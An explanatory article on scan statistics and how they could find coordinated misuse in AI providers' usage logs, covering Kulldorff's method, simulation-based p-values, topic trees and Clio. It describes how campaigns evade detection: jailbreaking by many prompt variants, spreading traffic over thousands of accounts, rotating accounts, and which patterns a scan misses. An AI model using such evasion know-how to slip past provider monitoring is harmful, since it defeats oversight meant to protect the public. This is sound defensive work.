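# Scan statistics for finding clusters of misuse in AI usage logs

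## What would a cluster of misuse look like in an AI provider's logs?

A scan statistic is a method for finding clusters, which are places, periods or groups in which some event happens more often than usual. The method searches a large set of overlapping candidates for the one with the greatest excess, then tests whether chance alone could have produced an excess that large. The statistician Martin Kulldorff developed the best-known version. Epidemiologists use it to look for outbreaks in data such as emergency department visits or pharmacy sales, counted by postal code.

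Companies that run AI models have a similar problem. They receive enormous numbers of requests, and software flags some as harmful. Some of the flagged requests may come from a group of people working together, or use a trick for getting around the safeguards that has begun to spread. A scan statistic might help find these clusters, but the method comes from disease surveillance, and there is little or no published work applying it to AI usage logs.

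### What the log contains

A usage log holds one row for each request. An invented row might read: account 4417, 3 March, 14:02, topic "computer security", flag "yes". Real logs contain more fields. Microsoft advises developers who build on its Azure OpenAI service to record the end user's identifier, the IP address, the application, the model, the length of the response and the result of the content filter. It advises against storing full prompts that contain personal data. Developers can instead keep a hash, a short code computed from the text, which lets an analyst match identical prompts without storing the text itself. The topic usually has to be added by a person or program that reads and classifies the request. Anthropic's Clio is one system that does this automatically.

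Few outsiders ever see a commercial log, but *WildChat* (2024) gives an idea of one. It is a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, gathered through a free service that required no account. In place of user names, it has only hashed internet addresses and rough locations, which are a poor substitute. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used a later release of 4.8 million conversations and treated each hashed address as a user. It first had to discard 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations. It also found huge spikes in the daily number of conversations late in the period. A search for clusters in that log would have picked up these spikes, even though there was no reason to think misuse had caused them.

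The length of the log also matters, because identifying an unusual day requires a record of ordinary ones. For consumer products, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for the text of flagged chats and seven years for the classifier's scores. For the company's most capable models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period starting in June 2026, even for business customers whose prompts the company previously didn't keep. A provider that deletes ordinary requests after a month has to save daily totals separately if it wants to compare this autumn with last autumn.

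### Why one flag says little

A flagged request is one that an automatic classifier has marked, rightly or wrongly, as harmful or as a jailbreak attempt (a prompt written to get a model past its safeguards). Wrong flags are common by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes setting classifiers to trigger on some requests that the company knows are probably benign, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A flag may therefore come from a pharmacology student's harmless question. The classifiers also miss some dangerous requests, sometimes because users deliberately trick them.

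Providers respond by looking at how flags accumulate. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes a system in which classifiers label each prompt and response, then algorithms score the customer's pattern of use. Frequent or severe flags and repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score, and a review follows before Microsoft acts. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar system for its models with the strongest hacking abilities. Once suspicious signals pass certain thresholds, the company may limit access while it reviews the activity. Some attacks can hardly be carried out with a single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work.

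A running score for each customer should catch an attacker who does all this from one account, but it is much less effective against an operator with thousands of accounts.

### Campaigns spread over many accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed three campaigns of that sort, which *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies ordinarily do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders to do it to Claude. The campaigns ranged from about 150,000 exchanges to 13 million. In total, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. A programmer who relies on Claude all day could plausibly send that many in a few weeks. Anthropic published no breakdown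 by account, so some accounts may have been conspicuous, but the average one need not have stood out.

The content of a single prompt was little evidence of misuse either. Anthropic published an approximate example, an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write the same. The campaign became apparent because variations on that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes the pattern harder to detect by counting requests.

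Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a much larger campaign that the company attributes to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Even a simple per-account limit should detect that rate. Anthropic made the attribution, and ThePrint reported it as an allegation.

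A smaller case in the same report shows better why the grouping matters. One person in Bangladesh produced fabricated political news in Bengali, rotating through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. A program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, for a total of at least 1,500 headlines. That is about a hundred batches, or three to four per account, so counting by account would have shown 29 light users. If a classifier had flagged the batches, counting fabricated Bengali news by topic and week would have shown about a hundred nearly identical batches in one place. A candidate cluster like this one, a set of users or topics over a stretch of time, is called a window.

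A larger window can hide misuse. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was writing software for military drones, but the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Adding up the activity of all nine would have hidden the misuse in the ninth. Another account in the report was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, so even a single account can combine many users' activity. The main attraction of a method that tries many groupings is that an analyst cannot know beforehand which one will show the excess.

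A scan statistic that counts flagged requests cannot find misuse that was never flagged, whatever window it uses. A China-based studio ran a network of dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, with about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and the deception was not visible in any single exchange, so a count of flagged requests could have stayed near zero. Anthropic credits its discoveries to its own detection systems, internal investigations and outside tips, and does not mention scan statistics.

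### Three reasons for a rising count

Flags on a topic may go up because misuse increased, because traffic increased, or because the provider changed the classifier. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Requests that day | Flagged requests | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| More traffic | 15,000 | 150 | 1.0% |
| Changed classifier | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
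| More misuse | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |

Dividing the counts by traffic shows when a rise is due to a busy day. It doesn't distinguish a changed classifier from more misuse, because the two rows are identical. To tell those apart, the provider needs information beyond the counts, such as the date of the last classifier update or the result of running the old classifier on the new requests.

A new classifier can create what looks like a cluster of misuse, because it often changes the number of flags on some topics but not others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier so that it triggers on many fewer benign biology requests. Flags on biology should then fall while flags on other topics stay the same, even though users are asking the same things as before. An update in the opposite direction would produce a sudden rise in flags on one topic, as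 a cluster of misuse would.

People also misread counts of this kind outside AI companies. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, discusses reports of AI-related child sexual abuse material that online companies sent to the US clearing house for such reports. Companies sent 485,000 in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon alone sent 380,000 of the 485,000, and its reports did not necessarily correspond to 380,000 AI-generated items. A reader who saw only the totals could easily have concluded that the abuse itself had increased sevenfold.

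The baseline is the pattern of flagged requests that a provider expects when nothing unusual is happening. A window's expected count is the number of flagged requests the baseline predicts for that window. In the table, a baseline that accounts for traffic would give the busy day an expected count of 150, so that day's count would not be unusual.

### Chance, and the cost of looking in many places

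Even with a perfect baseline, counts vary by chance. Suppose a topic with an expected count of four flagged requests a day received nine today. The increase could be a cluster of misuse or random variation.

Answering this requires a null model, a statistical description of ordinary traffic. The simplest assumes that flagged requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, so daily counts follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of four a day, a count of nine or more occurs on 2.1% of days. This figure is the p-value, the probability, if the null model is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the nine requests are innocent, because that also depends on how common real campaigns are, which the null model doesn't include.

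Suppose the provider raises an alarm whenever the topic's daily count reaches nine. The false-positive rate, which is the share of checks on ordinary traffic that raise an alarm, is then 2.1%, or about one day in 47, which most security teams could tolerate.

But providers watch many topics at once. With 100 independent topics, each averaging four flagged requests a day, the chance that at least one reaches nine on an ordinary day is 88%. This is the multiple-testing problem, and it gets worse with the conventional 5% threshold. The chance that 100 independent tests produce no false alarms is 0.95 to the 100th power, or 0.6%, so at least one false alarm occurs 99.4% of the time. Neill and Moore note in *Anomalous Spatial Cluster Detection* (2005) that the expected number of false alarms is the number of places tested times the threshold, which here is five a day.

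A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real misuse. Dividing 5% by the 100 tests allows each a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, so a topic must reach 13 flagged requests to raise an alarm. At least one false alarm then occurs on fewer than 3% of ordinary days. But if a campaign doubles the rate on one topic from four flagged requests a day to eight, the old threshold of nine detects it on a given day 41% of the time, and the threshold of 13 only 6% of the time.

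Testing each topic separately can also miss misuse spread across related topics, because several modest excesses may together be stronger evidence than any one alone. Neill and Moore illustrate this with neighbouring postal codes. Suppose five related topics each receive seven flagged requests on a day when the provider expected four. A topic receives seven or more by chance on 11% of days, so none of the five is remarkable by itself. Their combined total is 35 against an expected 20, and a total that high occurs by chance on only about 0.15% of days.

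That last figure holds only if the analyst picked those five topics in advance. There are more than 75 million ways to choose five topics out of 100, and a search through all of them would find a set that looks significant in almost any data. Kulldorff's scan fixes the list of windows beforehand, then runs the same search on the real log and on many datasets simulated from the null model. The best window in the real log must score higher than the best windows in the simulated datasets, which were picked from just as many candidates.

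## How does Kulldorff's scan find and test a cluster?

The search for the best window is older than Kulldorff's work. In 1961 Joseph Naus, a Harvard graduate student, spent much of his time with a research group that worked for the US Navy. A colleague gave the group a problem about random points that bunch together. Glaz, Pozdnyakov and Wallenstein (2009), in *Scan Statistics*, suggest that the Navy was probably thinking of ships building up in one part of the ocean.

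In the simplest version of the problem, we scatter N points at random on a line, slide an interval of fixed width from one end to the other, and calculate the probability that the interval covers k or more points at some position. A sliding interval catches clusters that fixed divisions would split. If a burst of flagged requests runs from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m., daily totals split it at midnight, but a sliding two-hour interval will cover all of it at some position. The probability is harder to calculate for a sliding interval because neighbouring positions share most of their points, so their counts are correlated. In 1965 Naus published results for the line and for a rectangle moving over a square. For the rectangle, Costa and Kulldorff (2009), in *Applications of Spatial Scan Statistics*, credit Naus with formulas for upper and lower bounds on the probability.

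Naus's rectangle had one fixed size, and the points were equally likely to fall anywhere. Neither condition suits a disease map, because nobody knows the size of an outbreak in advance and most cases occur in cities, where most people live. *An up-to-date review of scan statistics* (Abolhassani and Prates, 2021) describes a 1987 attempt by Openshaw and colleagues, who drew circles of many sizes all over a map and tested each one separately. With so many tests, their program marked clusters even on maps where the cases were completely random.

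Kulldorff and Nagarwalla kept the circles of many sizes but replaced the separate tests with a single test of the best circle. They published the method in *Spatial disease clusters* (1995) and illustrated it with leukaemia cases in upstate New York. Kulldorff's 1997 paper extended it to any collection of windows of varying size and proved some of its properties.

### Listing the windows

An epidemiologist starts with a map divided into areas, such as counties, and knows the population and number of cases in each. To form windows, the epidemiologist usually takes one area as a centre, adds its nearest neighbour, then the next nearest, and continues until the group holds half the total population. The centre alone is the first window, and each addition makes another. The epidemiologist then repeats this with each of the other areas as the centre.

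*A spatial scan statistic for zero-inflated Poisson process* (Cançado, da-Silva and da Silva, 2013) used this procedure on an artificial map of 203 cells with 1,000 people in each. The procedure gives up to 101 windows per centre, or about 20,500 in total, some of them duplicates. Allowing every possible set of cells would give more than 10^61 windows, most of them made of scattered pieces that no local outbreak would produce. In a usage log, topics or accounts would have to replace areas.

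### Scoring one window

Suppose a provider has a log of 1,000,000 requests, of which a classifier has flagged 2,000. One window contains 20,000 requests, or 2% of the log. If flags were equally common everywhere, the window would contain about 2% of the flagged requests, which is 40, but it contains 70.

Three symbols are enough to score it:

- C is the number of flagged requests in the whole log (2,000).
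- c is the number of flagged requests inside the window (70).
- E is the window's expected count (40).

It follows that 1,930 flagged requests lie outside the window, where the baseline predicts 1,960.

The score compares two explanations of these counts. Under the null model, flagged requests occur at the baseline rate both inside and outside the window. Under the alternative, the rate is higher inside than outside, and each rate takes whatever value fits the data best. Here the best-fitting rates are 70/40, or 1.75 times the baseline, inside the window and 1,930/1,960, or 0.985 times the baseline, outside. The likelihood of an explanation is the probability of the observed data if that explanation is true. Dividing the likelihood of the alternative by that of the null model gives the likelihood ratio, and its natural logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio, or LLR. For counts that follow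 a Poisson distribution it works out as

LLR = c ln(c/E) + (C − c) ln((C − c)/(C − E))

when c is greater than E. Otherwise the LLR is 0, because the scan looks only for excesses.

In the example, the first term is 70 ln(1.75), or 39.2. The second is 1,930 ln(0.985), or −29.8. It is negative because the total is fixed, so an excess inside the window means a shortage outside. The sum is 9.4, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 12,000.

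A simpler score, such as the number of extra flags or the ratio of observed to expected flags, would rank the wrong windows highest. The table compares the example with two other invented windows from the same log.

| Window | Expected | Observed | Extra flags | Observed/expected | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 | 1.3 |
| The example | 40 | 70 | 30 | 1.75 | 9.4 |
| Half the log | 1,000 | 1,030 | 30 | 1.03 | 0.9 |

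The very small window has the highest ratio, but two extra flags could easily be luck. The window covering half the log has as many extra flags as the example window, but a count that averages 1,000 often varies by 30. The LLR accounts for both the ratio and the size of the count, so it can rank windows of very different sizes on one scale.

However, the score is relative. If the rate of flagged requests doubled throughout the log, the total C and every expected count would also double, and no window would stand out. Allévius and Höhle (2017) report in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* that Tango and colleagues criticised Kulldorff's scan for this weakness. Neill and colleagues developed a variant that calculates expected counts from past data alone, so a general rise remains visible.

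### When each request is simply flagged or not

The Poisson score uses only the flagged requests and an expected count. Kulldorff also derived a score from the Bernoulli model, in which each request is either flagged or not, and the probability of being flagged is higher inside the window than outside. In this version, the expected count is always C × n/N, where N is the number of requests in the log (1,000,000) and n is the number in the window (20,000).

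The Bernoulli score equals the Poisson score plus two matching terms for the requests that the classifier did not flag:

(n − c) ln((n − c)/(n − E)) + (N − n − C + c) ln((N − n − C + c)/(N − n − C + E))

In the example, the window has 19,930 unflagged requests, close to the 19,960 expected under the baseline. The two extra terms in the Bernoulli score therefore add only about 0.02, so the Bernoulli score is 9.43 and the Poisson score is 9.40.

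The two models agree in this way whenever flags are rare and the Poisson baseline is proportional to the number of requests, but they diverge when flags are common. Suppose the same 2,000 flags came from a log of only 10,000 requests, and the window held 200 requests with 70 flagged. The Poisson score would still be 9.4, but the Bernoulli score would be 12.5. With one request in five flagged, counts vary less by chance than a Poisson distribution implies, so 70 flags in the window is more surprising than the Poisson score suggests.

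The advantage of the Poisson model is that analysts can calculate the expected counts however they like. Cancer researchers use it to adjust for age, because an area with many older residents should have more cases. A provider could similarly set a higher expected count of flags for a topic on which its classifier is known to produce many false positives.

### Keeping the maximum

The computer calculates the LLR of every window and keeps the largest, which is the scan statistic. Epidemiologists call the window that produced it the most likely cluster. Every dataset has a most likely cluster, even a dataset with no misuse, so this window is only the best candidate for a real cluster.

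Suppose the window with 70 flags has the highest score of 100,000 windows. If the analyst had picked that window before seeing the data, the 70 flags would be overwhelming evidence of a cluster. Without a cluster, each of the 2,000 flags has a 2% chance of landing in the window, and the probability of 70 or more landing there is about 9 in a million. The usual large-sample approximation, which needs only the LLR, gives about 7 in a million.

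But the analyst did not pick this window in advance. The approximation applies roughly to windows of any size, so each of the 100,000 windows has about a 7 in a million chance of reaching 9.4 in ordinary traffic. On average, 0.7 windows will reach it. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 50%. Because they overlap, a chance bunch of flags tends to raise the scores of many windows at once, so high scores come in groups and fewer logs contain any. The true probability is therefore below 50%, but how far below depends on how the windows overlap, and nobody has found a general formula for it.

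This correction has settled at least one public alarm, over an apparent excess of brain cancer in Los Alamos, New Mexico, home of a nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Evaluating cluster alarms* (1998), Kulldorff and colleagues scanned places and periods and found that the excess was not statistically significant.

### Calibrating the maximum by simulation

Since no formula is available, the scan compares the real log's maximum with the maximums of simulated logs, a method called Monte Carlo calibration. The method has four steps for the invented log.

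1. Take the 2,000 flags and deal them out again at random, so that each part of the log receives flags in proportion to its expected count. The result is a log that contains no cluster except by chance.
2. Score all 100,000 windows in the simulated log and write down only the highest LLR.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, usually 999.
4. Put the real maximum in a list with the 999 simulated ones and find its rank, counting from the top.

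The p-value is R/(S + 1), where R is the rank of the real maximum and S is the number of simulations. Suppose 130 of the 999 simulated maxima are 9.4 or higher (this number is also invented, but it is plausible for windows that overlap heavily). The real maximum then ranks 131st, and the p-value is 131/1,000, or 0.131. An ordinary log would therefore produce a window at least this extreme about one time in eight, although the window looked like a 9-in-a-million event.

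The second step corrects for the search by recording the highest score anywhere in each simulated log. Because 9.4 is the highest score anywhere in the real log, this compares like with like, even though the winning window differs in almost every simulation. If an analyst instead recorded the original window's score in each simulated log, that score would nearly always be far below 9.4, and the calculation would return the figure of 9 in a million, which applies only to a window chosen in advance.

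The p-value is exact even with few simulations. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* (Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff, 2010) explains why, using 19 simulations as an example. If the null model is true, the real dataset and the 19 simulated ones all come from the same process, so each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest maximum. An analyst who raises an alarm only when the real dataset has the highest maximum therefore has a false-positive rate of exactly 1/20, or 5%. The same argument works for 99 or 999 simulations, or for any number of simulations S where the chosen false-positive rate multiplied by S + 1 is a whole number.

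Running more simulations is still worthwhile because it makes the test better at detecting real clusters. With only 19, one simulated log with an unusually high score is enough to hide a real campaign. With 999, the result is significant at the 5% level as long as the real log ranks 50th or higher.

The argument assumes that the null model is true. The simulations show how searching affects the highest score when flags occur independently and the expected counts are right. They don't test whether real traffic meets those conditions.

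### P-values below one in a thousand

With 999 simulations, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,000. A log gets this p-value whenever its top score ranks first, whether it barely beats the highest simulated score or is five times as high.

This hardly matters for a single study, but it matters a great deal to a team that scans every day, because a threshold of 5% would give a false alarm about every 20 days. Abrams and colleagues consider thresholds of 1/365 and 1/3,650, which correspond to one expected false alarm a year and one every ten years. An alarm at the stricter threshold is possible only with at least 3,649 simulations, and they suggest 99,999 or more for good power. Each extra decimal place in the p-value takes ten times as many simulations. In the invented log, 999 simulations require scoring about 100 million windows, and 99,999 would require scoring 10 billion.

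Their shortcut is to run a modest number of simulations, fit a smooth curve to the simulated maxima and read small p-values off the tail of the curve. They chose the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. It has two parameters, and both follow from the average m and standard deviation s of the simulated maxima:

β = s√6/π and μ = m − 0.5772β

The p-value for a real maximum of x is then 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)).

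Suppose the 999 simulated maxima in the example have an average of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Then β is 1.01 and μ is 7.41, and a real maximum of 9.4 has a p-value of 0.131, the same as the simulations gave. If the window had contained 80 flagged requests instead of 70, its LLR would be 15.9, which would probably exceed all 999 simulated maxima. The lowest p-value that ranking can give is 0.001, but the Gumbel curve gives 0.00024, or about 1 in 4,000, which would pass even the ten-year threshold.

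Using the curve this far into the tail is risky unless it has the right shape there. Abrams and colleagues checked this with 600 simulated cases spread over 245 counties in the northeastern United States. They generated 100 million datasets to establish the true distribution of the maximum, then fitted curves to batches of 999 and measured the true false-alarm rate of each curve's threshold.

| Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate with the Gumbel curve |
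|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000006 |

The Gumbel curve's small errors in the far tail are conservative, whereas the normal, lognormal and gamma distributions all gave p-values that were much too small. The Gumbel curve also needed only about a tenth as many simulations as ranking did to reach the same power. It did worse in two extreme settings. It was far too conservative with only six cases on the whole map, and it raised false alarms at twice the intended rate of 0.00001 when windows were limited to single counties. Any scan with a short list of windows could have the same false-alarm problem, because the Gumbel curve suits a maximum taken over a great many values.

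These checks test the Gumbel curve against data simulated from the null model. On real data, ranked and Gumbel p-values can both be misleading, as Neill found in a study of three medical datasets cited by Allévius and Höhle. Neill had to set a much stricter threshold than the nominal one to reduce false alarms to an acceptable level. Comparing the day's top score with top scores from past days worked better and needs no simulation.

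### Adding time

The scan so far covers the whole period at once, so it can miss a short burst in a long period. For example, suppose a group of users sends 2% of the requests in a log that covers 60 days of steady traffic, again with 2,000 flags in total. Their expected count is 40 for the full period and 2 for any three days. If they produce ten extra flags in the last three days, the 60-day window has 50 flags against an expected 40, which gives an LLR of only 1.2. The three-day window has 12 against an expected 2, which gives an LLR of 11.5.

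The space-time version of the scan finds such bursts by varying the period as well as the place. Abrams and colleagues suggest picturing each day as a separate map and the whole period as a stack of maps. A circle drawn on one map and extended through several others makes a cylinder, whose base is a set of places and whose height is a stretch of time. Each cylinder is a window. The LLR formula stays the same, with c and E now counted inside the cylinder, and the simulations scatter events over both places and days.

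The number of cylinders depends on whether the scan is retrospective or prospective. A retrospective scan includes clusters that have already ended. With 60 days of data and a maximum cluster length of seven days, it combines each circle with 399 periods. A prospective scan, meant for catching outbreaks in progress, considers only cylinders that reach the present day, which leaves seven periods for each circle.

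Allévius and Höhle ran a prospective scan on cases of meningococcal disease, a dangerous bacterial infection, in the 413 districts of Germany. They repeated it every month through 2004 and 2005, using up to six months of data each time. In most months the most likely cluster centred on four districts in the west of the country, including the city of Aachen, where other researchers had confirmed a cluster. But the scan also signalled during much of the two years, more than Allévius and Höhle found plausible. They suspected that the Poisson model fit the data poorly because most districts report no cases in most months.

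Most users run the scan in SaTScan, a free program that Kulldorff began writing at the US National Cancer Institute. According to NCI's *SaTScan* page, the program offers the Poisson and Bernoulli models and a permutation model that needs only the cases. It has included Gumbel p-values since version 9.

### What Kulldorff proved about power

The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when a real cluster exists. If a cluster could be in more than one location, no test has the most power in every location among tests with the same false-positive rate, because a test can always gain power in one location by giving some up elsewhere. For example, an analyst who scanned only the topic of computer security would be more likely than Kulldorff's scan to detect a cluster in that topic, but would miss clusters in all other topics.

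Kulldorff therefore proved a more limited result in the 1997 paper, which Cançado and colleagues restate. The datasets that raise an alarm can be grouped by which window scores highest in each. Kulldorff proved that replacing one window's group with a different set of datasets cannot make the test better at detecting a cluster in that window, as long as the other windows' groups and the overall false-positive rate stay the same. Kulldorff called a test with this property individually most powerful.

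A second theorem shows that once the scan has raised an alarm, the alarm will stand however the flagged requests outside the winning window are moved around outside it. The winning window's score depends only on c, E and C, which don't change, so the maximum cannot fall. The threshold also stays the same, because the simulated maxima depend only on the total and the baseline. This justifies treating the winning window as the reason for the alarm, whereas many other tests for clustering can show only that events are bunched somewhere on the map.

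Both theorems assume that events occur independently and that the expected counts are correct up to a common factor. The result about power also assumes a single cluster whose exact outline is on the list of windows, with one rate throughout the cluster and a lower rate everywhere else. That theorem does not apply to a campaign that covers half of one window and a third of another, although the scan may still find it.

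The theorems also don't give a figure for the power. Cançado and colleagues measured it in a simulation that meets the assumptions well, with 507 cases on their map of 203 cells. They made the cluster strong enough that a test applied to exactly the right cells would detect it 99.9% of the time. The scan, which had to find the cells itself, detected it 95% of the time, so having to search lowered the detection rate by about five percentage points. On average, the reported cluster included 85% of the people in the real one, and 13% of the people in the reported cluster lived outside the real one.

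They then broke one assumption by making 15 of the 203 cells unable to report any cases, as happens when a town has no clinic to diagnose a disease. On maps with no cluster, the ordinary Poisson scan raised false alarms 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because it compared them with simulated maps that spread cases over all 203 cells when only 188 could report any.

The same mistake can change the conclusion of a real study. When Cançado and colleagues scanned breast cancer deaths in the Brazilian state of Tocantins for 2008, the Poisson scan found a cluster in one municipality, Araguaína, with a p-value of 0.002. Many of the state's municipalities had no working mammography machine and had recorded no deaths from the disease. When they treated those municipalities as unable to report in the null model, the p-value of the best cluster rose to 0.77. It was 0.18 when they used a version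 of the scan that estimates which zeros are false.

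## What replaces the map when the data are users, topics and times?

Kulldorff's circles depend on distances, but a usage log has no obvious distance between a question about phishing and one about explosives, or between two accounts.

The circles also keep the list of windows short, and any substitute has to do the same. Neill and Moore recommend windows that resemble the clusters the analyst hopes to find, cover all the data, and overlap enough that a cluster on the edge of one window falls well inside another. A scan with too few windows misses clusters that match none of them, but adding too many slows the search and makes each particular cluster harder to detect.

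For a usage log, the windows could be branches of a topic tree, neighbourhoods of similar requests, groups of linked accounts or combinations of attributes such as language and country. Of these, the topic tree has the closest precedent in disease surveillance.

### Branches of a topic tree

A topic tree divides requests into broad topics and then into narrower ones. For example, a tree might have "computer security" near the top, "phishing" below it and "emails that imitate banks" at the bottom. Each topic's window contains the requests in that topic and in every topic below it. A scan of the tree can therefore find a sharp rise in one narrow topic or a modest rise across a whole branch.

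Kulldorff and two colleagues published a tree-based scan in 2003. Drug-safety researchers use it to look for unexpected side effects, with a tree of diagnosis codes in place of the map. *A tree-based scan statistic for database studies with time-to-event outcomes* (2026) gives the general form, which scores every node and keeps the highest score. A node can have more than one parent, so malware that steals medical records could belong under both "computer security" and "health".

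Greene, Latash and colleagues (2025) combined the tree with time in *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*. At the New York City Health Department, they scanned genetic data from COVID-19 and *Salmonella* patients every week. *Salmonella* is a common cause of food poisoning. In the coronavirus tree, each variant is a node with its subvariants below it.

Health departments often look for *Salmonella* outbreaks with a fixed rule. A common one requires at least three patients within 60 days whose bacteria differ in no more than ten of the genes compared, with at least two differing in no more than five. The tree-temporal scan needs no such cut-offs, because it tries every level of the tree and many lengths of time. For the coronavirus, Greene and colleagues tried every period from the most recent 14 days to the most recent 28. With these 15 periods,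 a search of 200 nodes covered 3,000 windows and took 4 minutes and 15 seconds, including the simulations. For *Salmonella*, they tried every length from 1 to 90 days. A provider looking for a jailbreak that spreads overnight would also need short windows.

### Expected counts from node and time totals

Nobody knows how many people are "at risk" of a particular variant, so this scan can't calculate expected counts from a population. Instead, it uses each node's share of all cases, which the null model assumes stays constant over time. In Greene and colleagues' example, a node has 5.4% of the cases in the baseline period, before the window begins. If 100 new cases arrive during the window, the node's expected count is 5.4. Similarly, if phishing had made up 5.4% of a provider's flagged requests in the past, the provider would expect 5.4 of the next 100 to be about phishing.

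To simulate a dataset without clusters, the computer leaves every case at its node and shuffles the dates among the cases. This keeps each node's total and each day's total but removes any link between node and date. Statisticians call this conditioning on the node totals and the time totals. As a result, a topic with many flags all year does not count as a cluster, and neither does a busy day or a delay in processing.

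With shuffled dates, the average count in a window is

expected count = node total × window total / total for the whole study period

This differs slightly from the 5.4% rule because the totals now include the window itself, which matters for a new node. The coronavirus variant EG.5.1 had 11 cases in the 12-week study period, all in the last 27 days. It had no earlier cases, so the 5.4% rule would give an expected count of zero and an infinite LLR. Greene and colleagues report an expected count of 2.5, which fits the formula above if about 23% of all cases fell in those 27 days. With 11 cases against an expected 2.5, the Poisson score is about 7.8, close to the 7.9 they report. A provider using the 5.4% rule would get the same zero expected count for every new jailbreak, since it has no history.

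Under the formula, a large cluster raises its own expected count, which makes its excess look smaller. Another variant had 213 cases in the 12 weeks, 107 of them in the last 28 days. Greene and colleagues put the excess at 78 cases, but the observed count is only about 55 above the expected count of 52.1.

Conditioning on both totals also hides some kinds of misuse. Like Kulldorff's original scan, this one misses a rise that affects every topic at once. That is useful when the cause is a stricter classifier, but it means the scan misses a general rise in misuse too. It also misses a campaign that runs at a steady rate for the whole study period, because the campaign becomes part of the baseline. Because the scan uses only flagged requests, it cannot distinguish a rise in chemistry flags caused by misuse from one caused by more students asking about chemistry during exam season.

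The scan can also miss a cluster if the tree puts its cases on different branches. Greene and colleagues warn that outbreaks from reptiles or backyard poultry often involve several unrelated types of *Salmonella*. A group that asked for malware, forged documents and explosives on successive days would be similarly hard to find in a topic tree.

### Clio, a topic tree made by a machine

Biologists maintain the tree of coronavirus variants. An AI provider has to make its own topic tree, and language models can do most of the work. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic's system does it:

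1. A small model summarises what the user asked for in each conversation.
2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, each gathered around its own centre.
4. A larger model names each group after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside.
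5. The larger model proposes broader categories, assigns each group to one of them and renames the categories to fit what they received. It repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, with 1,000 groups at the bottom of the tree and 10 at the top. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right top-level category. On a similar set about harmful topics, which would matter more for finding misuse, the figure was 84%. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could avoid forming its own cluster.

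Clio has helped Anthropic find coordinated misuse. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster led staff to investigate the accounts and remove them. Clio can display how fast a cluster is growing, but it isn't a scan statistic because it doesn't calculate how often ordinary traffic would produce the same growth.

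Anthropic's stated policy in 2024 was to take no automated enforcement action based solely on Clio's clusters, because a cluster may include people who have done nothing wrong. The same reasoning applies to a scan, where an alarm means that a window has more flagged requests than expected but is not evidence against every account in it.

Clio has since become Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside research groups designed their own studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives those groups more cautious guidance than the original paper did. It warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, that differences in cluster size may be random, and that cluster names sometimes overstate harm. Roughly 10% of Claude.ai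 conversations cover several topics, but the tool assigns each conversation to only one cluster. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories.

Samples of conversations also contain very little of some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations it analysed broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations, far too few to search for clusters. A scan would need all of the provider's flagged requests, which makes privacy a greater concern. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could sometimes recover private medical details from summaries produced by a local copy of Clio. *Urania* (2025) describes an alternative to Clio with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

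### Why the tree has to come first

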